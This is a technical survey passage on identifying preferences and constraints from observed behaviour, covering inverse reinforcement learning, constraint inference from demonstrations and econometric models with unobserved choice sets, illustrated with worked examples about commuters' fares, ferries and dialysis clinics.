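### Prediction without attribution

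The analyst can predict what people would do under tighter limits without an anchor, because every reward on the half-line gives the same prediction. For a limit of 1.20 dollars, he finds the point on the line where average spending is 1.20 dollars. At that point, people take the train 26 percent of the time, take the bus 42 percent and walk 32 percent. He needs to know only one fare, to convert the limit into dollars. In a sequential problem, the prediction also requires that the dynamics and starting point stay the same.

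The analyst can predict the effect of a looser limit only if he knows that the new limit will still bind. If Fay's limit rose to 2 dollars, she would spend 2 dollars a trip, but an unconstrained person who now behaves the same way would still spend 1.53. With no limit, the half-line allows any train share from 38 percent to nearly 100.

He also cannot tell why Gita takes the train so seldom. She may have a spending limit of 0.89 dollars a trip, or she may have no limit but dislike spending, with a weight of 1 per dollar. Both explanations fit her current choices, but they predict different responses to a change. If a travel allowance raised her limit to Fay's, she would take the train 38 percent of the time, whereas without a limit she would stay at 15.5 percent. If all fares doubled, she would still spend 0.89 dollars a trip with a limit, but would cut her spending to 0.61 dollars without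 one. So even a town that only wants to forecast behaviour needs to know whether people are short of money or careful with it.

### When the costs are known

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study one demonstrator and assume that the analyst knows the costs and limits. They prove that, for soft-optimal choice, the rewards that fit her behaviour are exactly

$$r=\lambda\log\pi+\text{(any shaping change)}+\sum_j\kappa_j\,c_j,\qquad \kappa_j\ge0,$$

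where the sum runs over the limits that she has reached. Without such a limit, this is the familiar ambiguity from potential shaping. Each binding limit adds a direction in which the reward can grow without any effect on behaviour.

Their example has two actions, and the second, driving, may be chosen at most three quarters of the time. Suppose driving is better by 2. Without the limit, the person would drive 88 percent of the time, but because of it she drives 75 percent. Her log odds are therefore 1.10, and any advantage of at least 1.10 explains her behaviour. An analyst who ignores the limit will infer exactly 1.10 and predict that she will still drive 75 percent of the time after the limit is removed.

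For exact predictions under every possible limit and every small change in dynamics, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour again require that the reward be identified up to a constant. Known features can make this possible, but they must now be independent of one another, and no combination of them may equal a shaping change plus a combination of the costs.

Fay's case shows how this works. Suppose the analyst knows the fares and assumes that people care only about speed, which is 2 for the train, 1 for the bus and 0 for walking. If $w$ is the weight on speed, her log odds give two equations:

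$$2w-3\kappa=0.5,\qquad w-\kappa=0.5.$$

The solution is $w=1$ and $\kappa=0.5$, so he needs only Fay's record, without an anchor. If the bus cost 1.50 dollars, fares would be proportional to speed, and he could no longer tell a weak taste for speed from a tight budget.

The result depends on the exclusion restriction that fares limit what people can do but do not affect what they want. Someone who dislikes paying in itself violates this restriction, and the analyst would count her dislike as part of her price. The analyst has assumed that no one is thrifty in this way and cannot test that assumption with his equations.

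### Options that nobody takes

A hard constraint removes an option, so there are no odds to compare. Suppose people in a riverside town can walk or take the bus, and none of 1,000 recorded trips is by ferry. There may be no ferry, the town may have banned it, or people may dislike it.

If the analyst gives the ferry its own utility, any value below about $-4.5$ is compatible with the record, since a higher value would make 1,000 trips without a ferry less than 5 percent likely. Removing the ferry from the feasible set fits slightly better than any finite utility. If nobody took an option, maximum likelihood therefore always favours treating it as unavailable rather than unwanted, however little evidence there is.

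Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. Their method infers groups of people with different tastes, along with a set of states forbidden to everyone. At each step, it forbids the unvisited state whose exclusion most improves the likelihood of the observed paths, and it stops when the improvement becomes small. In a six-by-six grid, given ten paths from someone who prefers grass and ten from someone who prefers rocks, it correctly marked the impassable water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless tiles that neither person had any reason to cross.

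How much removing an option improves the model's fit depends on how often the model predicts people will take it. If the ferry is as fast as the bus and the analyst assumes that only speed matters, his model predicts that people will take the ferry 42 percent of the time. The probability of ten trips without it is then only 0.4 percent, so he will quickly conclude that no ferry runs. But this conclusion about access depends on his assumption about tastes, because he would also reach it if a ferry ran but made everyone seasick.

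Observing one person who is known to have access can change what an analyst infers about everyone else's access. Suppose Jo lives beside the pier, and the analyst knows that the ferry runs and that she is aware of it and allowed to use it. If she never takes it in 100 trips, its utility is probably below $-2.2$. A neighbour who shared her tastes and had access would then take it on at most 3 percent of trips, so ten trips without it are almost no evidence about whether the neighbour has access. If Jo takes the ferry on 42 of her 100 trips, the neighbour's ten trips without it are strong evidence that the neighbour can't use it.

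Jo can't help him distinguish a ban from a missing ferry. If everyone else obeys the ban, their records look the same as they would if the ferry were missing. The distinction matters when a robot learns from people, because it should respect a ban but needn't avoid lifting a heavy box just because its owner wasn't strong enough.

### Inferring forbidden states from detours

An analyst who already knows what people want can infer their constraints from the options they pass up. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes known dynamics and a known cost for each task, such as the length of a path. (This cost is part of people's preferences, unlike the limited cost $c$ above.) If a demonstrator takes the lowest-cost permitted path, any lower-cost path that she could physically have taken must violate a constraint.

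Suppose a gardener walks around a lawn to reach her shed, although a shorter path crosses two patches of grass, A and B. If she cares only about distance, at least one of the patches must be forbidden, but we can't tell which from this walk. If she crosses B on another errand, the forbidden patch must be A. Chou and colleagues apply this reasoning to many cells at once by solving an integer program that marks every cell on a demonstrated path as safe and at least one cell on every path with a higher reward as unsafe.

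Chou and colleagues need to know the costs for the same reason as Gaurav and colleagues. If the gardener also dislikes wet grass, she may have walked around the lawn by choice rather than because of a constraint. Chou and colleagues note that if the constraint were treated as a penalty, it would be unclear whether a movement served to avoid the penalty or to reduce the true cost.

According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), the constraint an analyst learns, even with a known reward, is the set of states from which a violation has become unavoidable, which may differ from the rule itself. For example, a driver who must not hit a wall also avoids being ten metres from it at high speed. A driver with better brakes can safely come closer, so the analyst will learn a different constraint from her even though the rule is the same, and could mistake the difference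 in ability for a difference in rules.

### Different tastes under a common constraint

In the reverse of the two-budget problem, people have different tastes but face the same constraint. Drivers, for example, have different destinations and styles but follow the same rules. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how much an analyst can learn about such a constraint without knowing anything about the rewards.

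They describe each demonstrator's policy $\pi_i$ by its expected discounted feature totals $f(\pi_i)$, and assume that every limit applies to a weighted sum of these totals. If two policies respect such a limit, so does any policy whose totals lie between theirs. Suppose one driver spends 6 minutes a day in the fast lane and none close behind another car, and a second driver spends no time in the fast lane and 4 minutes close behind another car. If both are within the limits, then so is a driver who spends 3 minutes in the fast lane and 2 minutes close behind another car. In general, every policy in the set

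$$S=\Big\{\pi:\;f(\pi)=\sum_i\alpha_i f(\pi_i),\;\;\alpha_i\ge0,\;\;\sum_i\alpha_i=1\Big\}$$

is safe. The proof uses only the fact that the demonstrators stayed within the limits. It doesn't matter what they wanted or how well they achieved it, which is why the method needs no rewards. It also covers forbidden states, because forbidding a state is the same as limiting the expected number of visits to zero.

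Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe. For any policy outside $S$, there is some combination of rewards and constraints under which all the demonstrators are optimal and that policy is unsafe. The analyst can't rule that combination out without further assumptions.

The set may still be too small to be useful. To show that it eventually contains a best permitted policy for a new task, Lindner and colleagues assume that demonstrators are optimal and that the new reward comes from the same distribution as theirs. Optimal policies lie at the corners of the true safe set, and with enough demonstrators, every corner needed for new tasks will be demonstrated. If the true set has ten corners, their bound requires about 1,060 demonstrators for a 95 percent chance of losing no reward on the new task. If demonstrators are only approximately optimal, the bound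 grows exponentially with the number of features and with the planning horizon. With two features, $\gamma=0.9$ and a rationality parameter of 1, it exceeds two billion demonstrators. Both are worst-case bounds, and the safety guarantee does not depend on them.

The guarantee requires everyone to face the same constraint. If an analyst pools rich and poor shoppers, $S$ will include baskets that the poor can't afford. The analyst can safely use the set inferred from the poorest shoppers for everyone with at least as much money, but that set will leave out baskets that only richer shoppers can afford.

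### Why one shared penalty does not work

Lindner and colleagues prove that, for perfect maximisers, an analyst cannot always replace a shared constraint with one common penalty subtracted from each person's own reward, even when the rewards are all known. The same problem arises with soft-optimal people, because the price $\kappa$ depends on a person's reward as well as her limit. Suppose Gita has a neighbour with the same limit of 0.89 dollars who loves walking and values the train at $-1$, the bus at 0 and walking at 1. Without the limit, the neighbour would spend only 0.51 dollars a trip, so her price is zero while Gita's is 1, and no single penalty fits both women.

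Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, solve this by giving each task its own price. They assume that the analyst knows the reward $r_i$ for each of $K$ tasks and has demonstrations by a safe expert with policy $\pi_E^i$. Their method is a game:

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\kappa_1,\dots,\kappa_K\ge0}\;\sum_{i=1}^K\Big[J(\pi_E^i,\,r_i-\kappa_i c)-J(\pi^i,\,r_i-\kappa_i c)\Big].$$

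Here $J(\pi,r)$ is the expected total of $r$ under policy $\pi$. One player proposes a constraint $c$ from a class the analyst has chosen. For each task, a second player looks for the most rewarding behaviour that this constraint allows. The first player then revises the constraint to penalise behaviour that differs from the expert's. Repeating these steps leads to constraints that forbid highly rewarding behaviour the experts could have chosen but didn't.

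With a single task, the first player can do well by forbidding everything the expert didn't do, as in the ferry problem. With several tasks, she can't forbid a kitchen drawer that the expert ignored while making toast but opened while washing up. The tasks need to take the experts to different places, since ten versions of the same task would leave the same drawers unopened.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues give a condition under which the experts' behavior determines the constraint up to its scale. There must be as many experts as state-action pairs, each expert must be optimal and limited by the constraint, and none may behave like a mixture of the others. In the discounted problems considered here, the constraint's cost function remains ambiguous up to potential shaping even when the condition is met.

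They consider recovering the constraint too strong a goal, and prove a more useful result about new tasks. If tasks are drawn at random from one distribution and the analyst has seen enough of them, behaviour under the learned constraint is, on average over new tasks, almost as safe and rewarding as the experts'. The number of tasks the analyst needs grows with the square of the time horizon, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

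Kim, Swamy and colleagues object that the method of Lindner and colleagues can only reproduce mixtures of what demonstrators have already done, so it may perform very badly on a new task. This is true, but their own method can go beyond these mixtures only because it assumes that the rewards are known and that the constraint belongs to a restricted class. If either assumption is wrong, it may allow something unsafe. I would choose between the two methods based on how much the analyst knows about what people want. The analyst may well know the reward for a robot's assigned tasks, but has to infer it for commuters.

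If people are soft-optimal and he does know the reward, he may not need many tasks to learn a soft constraint. Subtracting Gita's apparent reward from her true one gives $\kappa c$, up to shaping, so one person who has reached her limit is enough. (This follows from the formula for the apparent reward and is not one of their results.) Having several tasks matters more for hard constraints, where he sees only what people avoid.

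### Four combinations of tastes and constraints

The table assumes soft-optimal people, a limit on average cost and an analyst who knows neither the reward nor the cost.

| Tastes | Constraint | What behaviour reveals | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | Only the apparent reward, so any true reward fits | Known costs, and features that don't duplicate them |
| Shared | Varied | The direction of the constraint, and a line that contains the reward | One person known to be unconstrained |
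| Varied | Shared | A set of behaviour that is certainly allowed, but nobody's tastes | Known rewards |
| Varied | Varied | Each person's apparent reward | The same person under different limits |

When both tastes and constraints vary, comparing Fay with Gita doesn't show which one explains the gap between them. Comparing Gita with herself still works if her limit changes and her tastes don't. Her two records then give a line of her own, and a period in which she has money to spare determines her reward. The analyst needs at least two records for each person instead of one, and has to know that nothing else about the person changed in between.

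## Theorems for data that do not record who is constrained

Suppose 60 percent of people choose A over B, but we don't know who had which option. If everyone had both, the logit formula with $\lambda=1$ makes A worth $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$ more than B. If a fifth of the people lack A, the others must choose it 75 percent of the time, since $0.8\times0.75=0.6$, and A is worth $\log 3=1.10$ more. If a fifth lack B instead, the others must choose A half the time, since $0.2+0.8\times0.5=0.6$, so people are indifferent. Collecting more single choices can't distinguish these cases, because all three predict the same 60 percent.

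The analyst can sometimes rank the options without knowing how many people lack each one. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) considers a model in which some people have only A, some have only B and the rest have both. The difference between the share with only A and the share with only B determines which quantile of people's utility differences the choices reveal. For example, if the share with only B is 20 percentage points larger than the share with only A, indifference would give A 40 percent of all choices. An observed share of 60 percent then shows that people prefer A, but not by how much.

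Repeated choices by the same people reveal more. Suppose each person chooses three times, independently, from an unchanging feasible set.

| Times a person chooses A | Everyone has both | A fifth lack A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 34% |
| 2 | 43% | 34% |
| 1 | 29% | 11% |
| 0 | 6% | 21% |

With 100 people, the two figures for choosing A every time are already more than two standard errors apart. The analyst can also find the reward using only the people who switch, since anyone who has chosen both options must have had both available. If a fifth of people lack A, switchers who choose A twice are three times as common as those who choose it once, so the odds of A against B are 3 to 1. If everyone has both, the ratio is 1.5 to 1, which is again the correct odds.

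But the table would look exactly the same if that fifth had A and would never choose it. As with the ferry that nobody took, even a thousand choices per person wouldn't separate the two explanations, and neither would sequential behaviour. The analyst can rule out dislike by assuming shared tastes, since people who are known to have A choose it 75 percent of the time. Otherwise he needs outside evidence, such as a timetable that shows where the trains stop. The difference matters if a town plans to give everyone access to A, because A's share would rise to 75 percent if a fifth of the people now lack it, but stay at 60 percent if they have it and would never choose it.

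Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) prove a general version of this equivalence in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*. For any model in which people choose from limited sets that don't change with prices or income, there is another in which everyone considers every option, ranks the excluded ones below all the others, and makes the same choices at all the prices and incomes studied.

The two models also give the same amount of money needed to compensate each person for a price change. If the fare for A rises, neither someone who lacks A nor someone who would never take it needs compensation. A town can therefore calculate what a fare rise costs people without knowing why some of them never travel by train. This result can fail when budgets are tight, because a higher fare may remove the train from a poor person's feasible set. For sets that shrink as prices rise, Bhattacharya and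 Martin obtain bounds instead of an exact answer.

### Assigning people to latent types

An analyst who does assume shared tastes can estimate the reward and the feasible sets together. Suppose there are several latent types, each with its own feasible set, and that a share $q_k$ of people belong to type $k$. If $\pi_\theta^{(k)}$ is the soft-optimal policy for the shared reward weights $\theta$ under type $k$'s actions and dynamics, the likelihood is

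$$L(\theta,q)=\prod_i\sum_k q_k\prod_t\pi_\theta^{(k)}(a_{it}\mid s_{it}).$$

The sum over types replaces the recorded feasible set in the earlier likelihood. It is outside the product over a person's choices because she belongs to the same type throughout. Any type whose feasible set lacks something she has chosen contributes zero.

If the analyst knew everyone's type, he could maximise the earlier likelihood. Expectation-maximisation replaces this knowledge with probabilities. It begins with a guess at the reward and the shares, and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that person $i$ belongs to type $k$:

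$$w_{ik}=\frac{q_k\prod_t\pi_\theta^{(k)}(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\sum_l q_l\prod_t\pi_\theta^{(l)}(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}.$$

It then updates the shares and the reward, counting each person partly as a member of every type that could have produced her record. With $N$ people, the new values are

$$q_k=\frac1N\sum_i w_{ik},\qquad \theta=\arg\max_{\theta'}\sum_i\sum_k w_{ik}\sum_t\log\pi_{\theta'}^{(k)}(a_{it}\mid s_{it}).$$

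The algorithm repeats these two steps until the numbers settle. No round lowers the likelihood.

In the example with three choices per person, suppose a fifth of people lack A and the analyst allows for two types, one with both options and one with only B. Anyone who has chosen A has both options, so the analyst is uncertain only about the people who chose B three times. He starts by guessing that 10 percent of people lack A and that A is worth 0.41 more than B.

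| Round | Share without A | Advantage of A | Chance that someone who always chose B lacks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0% | 0.41 | 63% |
| 1 | 13.5% | 0.82 | 84% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 1.00 | 92% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 1.07 | 94% |
| Limit | 20.0% | 1.10 | 94% |

The algorithm also converges when the data can't determine the answer. With one choice per person, the same starting guess leads in a single round to 8.7 percent without A and an advantage of 0.65. Starting from 20 percent instead leads to 15.4 percent and an advantage of 0.89. Both answers fit the data perfectly. Analysts should therefore try several starting points and treat different answers with equal likelihoods as a sign that they need better data. They also shouldn't start any share at zero, because it would stay there.

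The algorithm can't revise a type's feasible set one option at a time. If a possible member of the type has chosen A, removing A would make her record impossible. If no possible member has chosen A, adding it makes the fit worse. The analyst therefore has to start by listing every set he considers possible, then use the estimated shares to choose among them.

This list can be very long, with more than a million possible sets for 20 options. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) calls the calculation intractable for problems such as route choice. In sequential problems, the analyst must also recompute every type's policy each time he changes the reward.

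A common shortcut, which *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* traces to the economist Charles Manski, is to assume that each option is available with its own probability, independently of the others, and that at least one option is always available. With 20 options, this leaves 19 probabilities to estimate. But access to different options is usually correlated. Someone without a car, for example, cannot reach any out-of-town shop, and under the independence assumption those shops would all be unavailable together only by coincidence.

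### Recovering feasible sets from repeated choices

Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, show when repeated choices determine the feasible sets without either the logit formula or shared tastes. In their model, a person receives a feasible set $D$ once and then chooses from it $T$ times. If $m(D)$ is the share of people with that set and $F_t(y\mid D)$ is the probability that they choose option $y$ at time $t$, the overall share choosing $y$ is

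$$\Pr(y_t=y)=\sum_D m(D)\,F_t(y\mid D).$$

The analyst knows only the records of choices and wants to recover both $m$ and $F_t$. Aguiar and Kashaev prove that recovery is possible under three conditions. People with the same set must choose independently from one occasion to the next, they must choose every option in their set with positive probability, and different sets must lead to sufficiently different patterns of choice.

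The example shows how the proof uses three choices. If a fifth of people lack A, the first two choices have the following joint shares.

| | Second choice A | Second choice B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice A | 45% | 15% |
| First choice B | 15% | 25% |

If everyone had both options, the entries would be 36, 24, 24 and 16 percent. The rows would be proportional, so the table would have rank one. The actual rows aren't proportional and the rank is two, so there are two feasible sets. The analyst doesn't need to know the number of sets in advance.

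The third choice then separates the groups. Let $P$ be the table above and let $N$ be the part of it that comes from people whose third choice was A. Then

$$NP^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.3375&0.1125\\0.1125&0.0375\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.45&0.15\\0.15&0.25\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0\\0.25&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix, 0.75 and 0, are the probabilities of choosing A in the two groups. The eigenvectors, each scaled so its entries add up to 1, are $(0.75,0.25)$ and $(0,1)$. They give each group's probabilities of choosing A and B, so one group has both options and the other has only B.

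The condition on patterns of choice is a rank condition. For three or four choices per person, it requires that no set's list of choice probabilities be a weighted sum of the other sets' lists, so there can be no more sets than options. With more choices, the analyst can distinguish more sets by comparing the probabilities of whole sequences of choices. Aguiar and Kashaev prove that $2n+1$ choices are enough for $n$ options, whatever sets people have. That means seven trips per person if the options are train, bus and walking, and 41 purchases per person if there are 20 products.

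Three choices are enough if the sets are nested. In their example, people choose restaurants they can reach on foot, by bicycle or by car, and a cyclist can reach everything a pedestrian can. Budgets often produce nested sets too, because a richer shopper who faces the same prices can afford everything a poorer one can. Three choices are also enough if every set contains an option that no other set has, for example when each shopper considers the shop's own brand and one favourite.

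These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. With A and B, three choices would be enough even if some people had only A, some only B and some both, although the rank condition then asks for five. The switchers reveal how people with both options choose, and the analyst can subtract them from the totals. (This follows from the earlier calculation and is not one of the paper's results.)

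Habits can resemble missing options. Suppose everyone has both A and B, but on each later occasion a person repeats her last choice with probability 0.375. Then 34 percent choose A three times, exactly as when a fifth lack A. The rest of the data would distinguish the two cases, because under habit only 16 percent would choose B three times and the order A, A, B would be twice as common as A, B, A. Aguiar and Kashaev extend their theorem to people whose choices depend on the previous one, but the extension needs at least five choices from each person. It also requires an unchanging feasible set, so it doesn't cover a shopper who runs short of money before every payday.

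As when feasible sets are recorded, the choices of people who lack A don't show how much they would like it. The method also can't detect a person who has A and never wants it, because it assumes that everyone sometimes chooses each option in their set. After recovering the sets, the analyst can test for shared tastes by comparing the groups' odds of choosing one option over another, using options the groups have in common.

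### One variable for tastes and another for access

When each person chooses only once, the analyst can use variables that affect either preferences or which options are feasible, but not both. *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints* (Agarwal and Somaini, 2025) studies patients who need a place at a dialysis clinic, which may turn them away. It uses two exclusion restrictions. It assumes that distance to a clinic affects a patient's preference for it but not whether it admits her, and that the clinic's caseload affects admission but not her preference.

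Suppose there is one clinic. A patient goes there if its value to her, $u$, is greater than the burden of distance, $g$, and if the clinic admits her. It admits her as long as its caseload $z$ is below a cutoff $c$, which may differ between patients and be related to $u$ in any way. The share of patients who attend is therefore

$$S(g,z)=\Pr(u>g\ \text{and}\ c>z).$$

With invented numbers, this share might vary as follows.

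| | Quiet clinic | Busy clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who live near | 50% | 35% |
| Patients who live far away | 30% | 20% |

When the clinic is quiet, distance lowers attendance by 20 points, so 20 percent of patients would attend a near clinic but not a distant one and would get in if it were quiet. When the clinic is busy, distance lowers attendance by only 15 points. The difference means that 5 percent of patients would attend only if the clinic were near and would get in only if it were quiet. By repeating this subtraction over small changes in distance and caseload, the analyst recovers the joint distribution of $u$ and $c$, including any tendency for clinics to turn away the patients who most want to attend. With several clinics, the analyst repeats the subtraction for each one, so the calculation uses four shares for one clinic and sixteen for two.

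Suppose that caseload never varies and the analyst sees only the quiet column. The clinic might admit everyone, with 50 percent of patients wanting to attend if they live near it and 30 percent if they live far away. Or it might admit 60 percent of patients regardless of their tastes, with 83 percent wanting to attend if they live near it and 50 percent if they live far away. Both accounts predict that 50 percent of nearby patients and 30 percent of distant patients attend. Agarwal and Somaini prove that even unlimited variation in what affects preferences can't determine the distribution of tastes if some patients may have incomplete feasible sets.

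A large enough subsidy could still show that some people lack an option. Bhattacharya and Martin point out that if a subsidy makes an option the best one for almost everyone, the share who take it equals the share who can. In the example of A and B, the share who take A would approach 80 percent if a fifth of people lack it, and 100 percent if that fifth dislike it and enough money would change their minds. But the subsidy wouldn't show how much people without A would have liked it, which a town needs to know before extending access.

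If distance never varies, the analyst sees only one row. He learns how attendance falls as the clinic fills up, but not how strongly anyone wants to attend. Even if the clinic once had room for everyone, its attendance would show only how many patients preferred it at that distance. Patients who would travel one more kilometre would look the same as those who would travel a hundred more.

Agarwal and Somaini's theorem also requires that a higher caseload never makes admission more likely, and that one clinic's caseload doesn't affect admission to another. It recovers tastes and admission rules only over the range in which distance and caseload vary. If even the quietest clinic turns some patients away, the analyst needs further assumptions to predict what would happen if every clinic admitted everyone. Either exclusion restriction may also be wrong, because patients may dislike crowded clinics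 or clinics may favour people who live nearby.

Agarwal and Somaini estimate a version of the model with many clinics without listing every feasible set a person might face. They use a Gibbs sampler, which alternates between drawing feasible sets given people's utilities and drawing utilities given the sets. This resembles expectation-maximisation, but with random draws in place of the probabilities $w_{ik}$.

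Stronger assumptions about choice can replace one of the two variables. In *Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixtures of Multinomial Logit Models*, Li (2024) assumes that people of each type choose by the logit formula, and so needs only total sales in many markets and one set of instruments. Suppose only drivers can reach two out-of-town shops. Under the logit formula, the ratio of the two shops' sales depends on drivers' tastes but not on how many people drive, so the analyst can use it to learn about those tastes. But Li requires every type to have two options that no other type can choose. People without a car have none if drivers can also shop in town, so Li has to treat separately the case where one type can choose every option.

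Another approach tests whether responses to prices are symmetric. If everyone considers every option and income doesn't affect choices, a small rise in the bus fare moves as many people to the train as the same rise in the train fare moves to the bus. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl proposed using departures from this symmetry to detect prices that affect which options people consider. Bhattacharya and Martin give a counterexample in which everyone considers every option, yet one response is larger because money left over is worth more with one of the options. They also show that without income effects, responses can be symmetric even when people choose from limited sets of options. The test is therefore hard to interpret when people have different budgets, since income is then likely to affect their choices.

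### Bounds without a model of access

An analyst who observes only one choice per person and has no suitable variables can still narrow down people's tastes. Barseghyan and colleagues assume only that the analyst knows the smallest number of options anyone has, $\kappa$, which must be at least two. If there are $n$ options in total, a person is missing at most $n-\kappa$ of them, so she must choose one of her $n-\kappa+1$ best. This is true regardless of how her feasible set arose or how it is related to her tastes.

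With three options and at least two available to everyone, each person chooses her best or second-best option. A reward is then compatible with the data if, for every option $c$,

$$\Pr(\text{people choose }c)\le\Pr(c\text{ is one of their two best options}).$$

For larger $\kappa$, similar inequalities apply to groups of fewer than $\kappa$ options. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that these inequalities use all the information in the data, because for any reward that satisfies them, some pattern of feasible sets reproduces the observed choices exactly.

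In the town where half the people lack a train, the pooled shares are 33 percent for the train, 49 percent for the bus and 18 percent for walking. If utility is again a weight $w$ times speed, plus the random part of the logit model, the inequalities allow any $w$ between about $-0.88$ and 1.57. This range includes both the true weight of 1 and the naive estimate of 0.23. It also includes negative weights, so the analyst can't tell whether people like speed. At the lower end, people dislike it, and everyone whose second choice is the train happens to lack her first choice.

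If he also knew that only the train could be unavailable and that access was unrelated to tastes, he could use the ratio of bus trips to walking trips to get a weight of exactly 1. His range is wide because he makes neither assumption. I would still calculate the range first, because it shows how much of a more precise answer comes from the assumptions about access.

The inequalities rule out nothing if any number of people may have only one option. Barseghyan and colleagues allow for such people if the analyst can put a limit on their number. In the example with A and B, suppose that each person, whatever her tastes, has at most a 20 percent chance of having only one option. Let $p$ be the share of people who would choose A if everyone had both. The inequalities become

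$$0.6\le0.2+0.8\,p,\qquad 0.4\le0.2+0.8\,(1-p),$$

so $p$ lies between 50 and 75 percent, and A is worth between 0 and 1.10 more than B. If the limit applied only to the population as a whole, the people who lacked A might be exactly those who wanted it most. Then $p$ could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent and the advantage of A anywhere from $-0.41$ to 1.39.

To learn about the feasible sets as well, Barseghyan and colleagues further assume that the number of options a person has is unrelated to her unobserved tastes. In the commuting example, a weight of 1 then implies that at most half the town has all three options, which happens to be the true share. If more than half did, more people would take the train than do.

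If people's feasible sets depend on their tastes, bounds are still needed even when the data record everyone's set. Wang (2026) proves in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* that any pattern of choices from recorded menus could come from rational people if their tastes can affect which menus they receive. In his example, half the users of a delivery platform prefer a sushi restaurant and half prefer a pizzeria. The platform shows a second, more expensive sushi restaurant mainly to sushi lovers. Nobody orders from it, but the first sushi restaurant gets 90 percent of orders when the second is on the menu and 10 percent when it isn't.

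Wang's remedy is to use the frequency of each menu as well as the choices from it. Half the users see each menu, and every order shows whether the user prefers the first sushi restaurant or the pizzeria. The share who prefer the first sushi restaurant is therefore $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1$, which is exactly 50 percent. If everyone saw all three restaurants, between 45 and 50 percent would choose it, because 45 percent already chose it from all three and the other 5 percent chose it without seeing the expensive restaurant, which they might have preferred.

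Wang can replace such ranges with exact values by using data from several cities whose tastes differ, under a rank condition. The platform must use the same rule in every city, and the rule may depend on a person's tastes only through what she would choose from the menu.

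## Experiments with simulated demonstrators

In a simulation, researchers write down a reward, compute how demonstrators with that reward would behave, and give a learning method only the behaviour. They can then compare the learned reward with the true one, which nobody can do with people. Such experiments can test how easy it is to meet a theorem's conditions, how much data a method needs and what goes wrong when it has too little. But the simulated demonstrators usually choose by the same formula that the method assumes, and any reward they share was given to them by the researchers, so the experiments cannot test whether people choose by that formula or share tastes.

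### Demonstrators in different environments

Rolland and colleagues tested how often the rank condition for two demonstrators holds by drawing random pairs of environments, with 18 states and five actions each. In all 100 draws, the matrix had rank 35, the $2\cdot18-1$ that the theorem requires. This is not very surprising, because each pair gives 90 equations for 36 unknown values, and random equations are rarely redundant. Real situations differ in more orderly ways. For example, a closed railway line changes only a few transitions. Experiments in which the environments share some structure are therefore more informative.

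In one experiment, two experts move around a grid of 100 squares. One expert has a 20 percent chance on each move of ending up on a randomly chosen neighbouring square instead of where she intends to go, and the other has a 40 percent chance. The rank condition holds, and the method recovers the reward up to a constant. A general difference in ability, which affects every move from every square, can therefore be enough. Two equally error-prone experts with different discount factors are also enough.

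The next experiment adds wind, which blows in one of four directions and pushes the walker one square further with each move. Each state combines the walker's position with the current wind, so there are 400 states. The experts differ only in how often the wind blows in each direction. Because nobody can influence the wind, no number of experts can determine the reward up to a constant. Adding experts narrowed down the possible rewards up to the fourth expert, and a fifth made no difference. With four experts, every reward that fitted their behaviour also gave the right behaviour under wind patterns that none of them had faced.

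Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number of experts needed is linked to the number of wind directions. A short calculation that is not in their paper supports this. Given the current wind, a move has the same effect for every expert, and only the odds of the next wind differ. Comparing two experts therefore shows only how a shift in those odds changes the value of each square. Odds over four directions can shift in three independent ways, and it takes four experts to observe all three. A fifth expert's odds are a weighted sum of the first four, so her behaviour adds nothing new. The calculation also shows that, because a move has the same effect for every expert, the analyst can't tell whether they like a square or the step that leads to it.

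The investment model has a similar problem. A firm repeatedly decides how much to invest, and its state is its capital and its productivity, each with 20 levels. Productivity drifts regardless of what the firm does. Rolland and colleagues compared two firms, one with productivity shocks twice as large as the other's, and found a rank of 552 where 799 is needed. The drift accounts for only 19 of the 247 missing equations, because their theorem still allows a rank of up to 780 with a drifting variable of 20 levels. The other 228 are probably missing because investment changes both firms' capital in the same way. Even so, the two firms were enough to predict the behaviour of a third whose shocks were 15 times as large as the second's.

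Three known features resolve the remaining ambiguity: the firm's sales, its capital after depreciation and its current investment, with true weights of 1, 1 and $-1$. The enlarged matrix then has full rank, $2\cdot400+3=803$, and the method recovers the weights exactly. The approach is attractive because an accountant could read these features off a real firm's books, but the simulated firm's reward is a weighted sum of exactly these three features. If managers also cared about the size of their workforce, the method would have to attribute that preference to sales, capital or investment, and the experiment doesn't show how wrong the weights would then be.

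### Finite records and the choice of environment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour estimated the reward from between a thousand and a million demonstrations by each of two experts, instead of from the experts' exact policies. Both experts walk on a windy grid, one with a north wind and the other with an east wind. The wind pushes them one square further with a probability of 1, 10, 50 or 100 percent. Stronger wind increases the second principal angle between the two environments.

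They then used the learned reward to plan in two new environments. One had a south wind. The other had no wind, but each action did what a different action had done before, so a walker who copied the experts would go the wrong way at every step. Over ten repetitions, the learned reward was closer to the true one when the wind was stronger, and the plans based on it performed better in both new environments, as one would expect from their theorem about principal angles.

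Villin and colleagues let the learner choose where to observe the expert, and report that it then needs up to five times fewer demonstrations. This figure is consistent with an experiment on 100 small mazes. All the mazes have the same three goal squares but different walls, and in some the walls block every goal. A learner that went through the mazes in turn needed 100 demonstrations to perform as well as the active learner did with 20.

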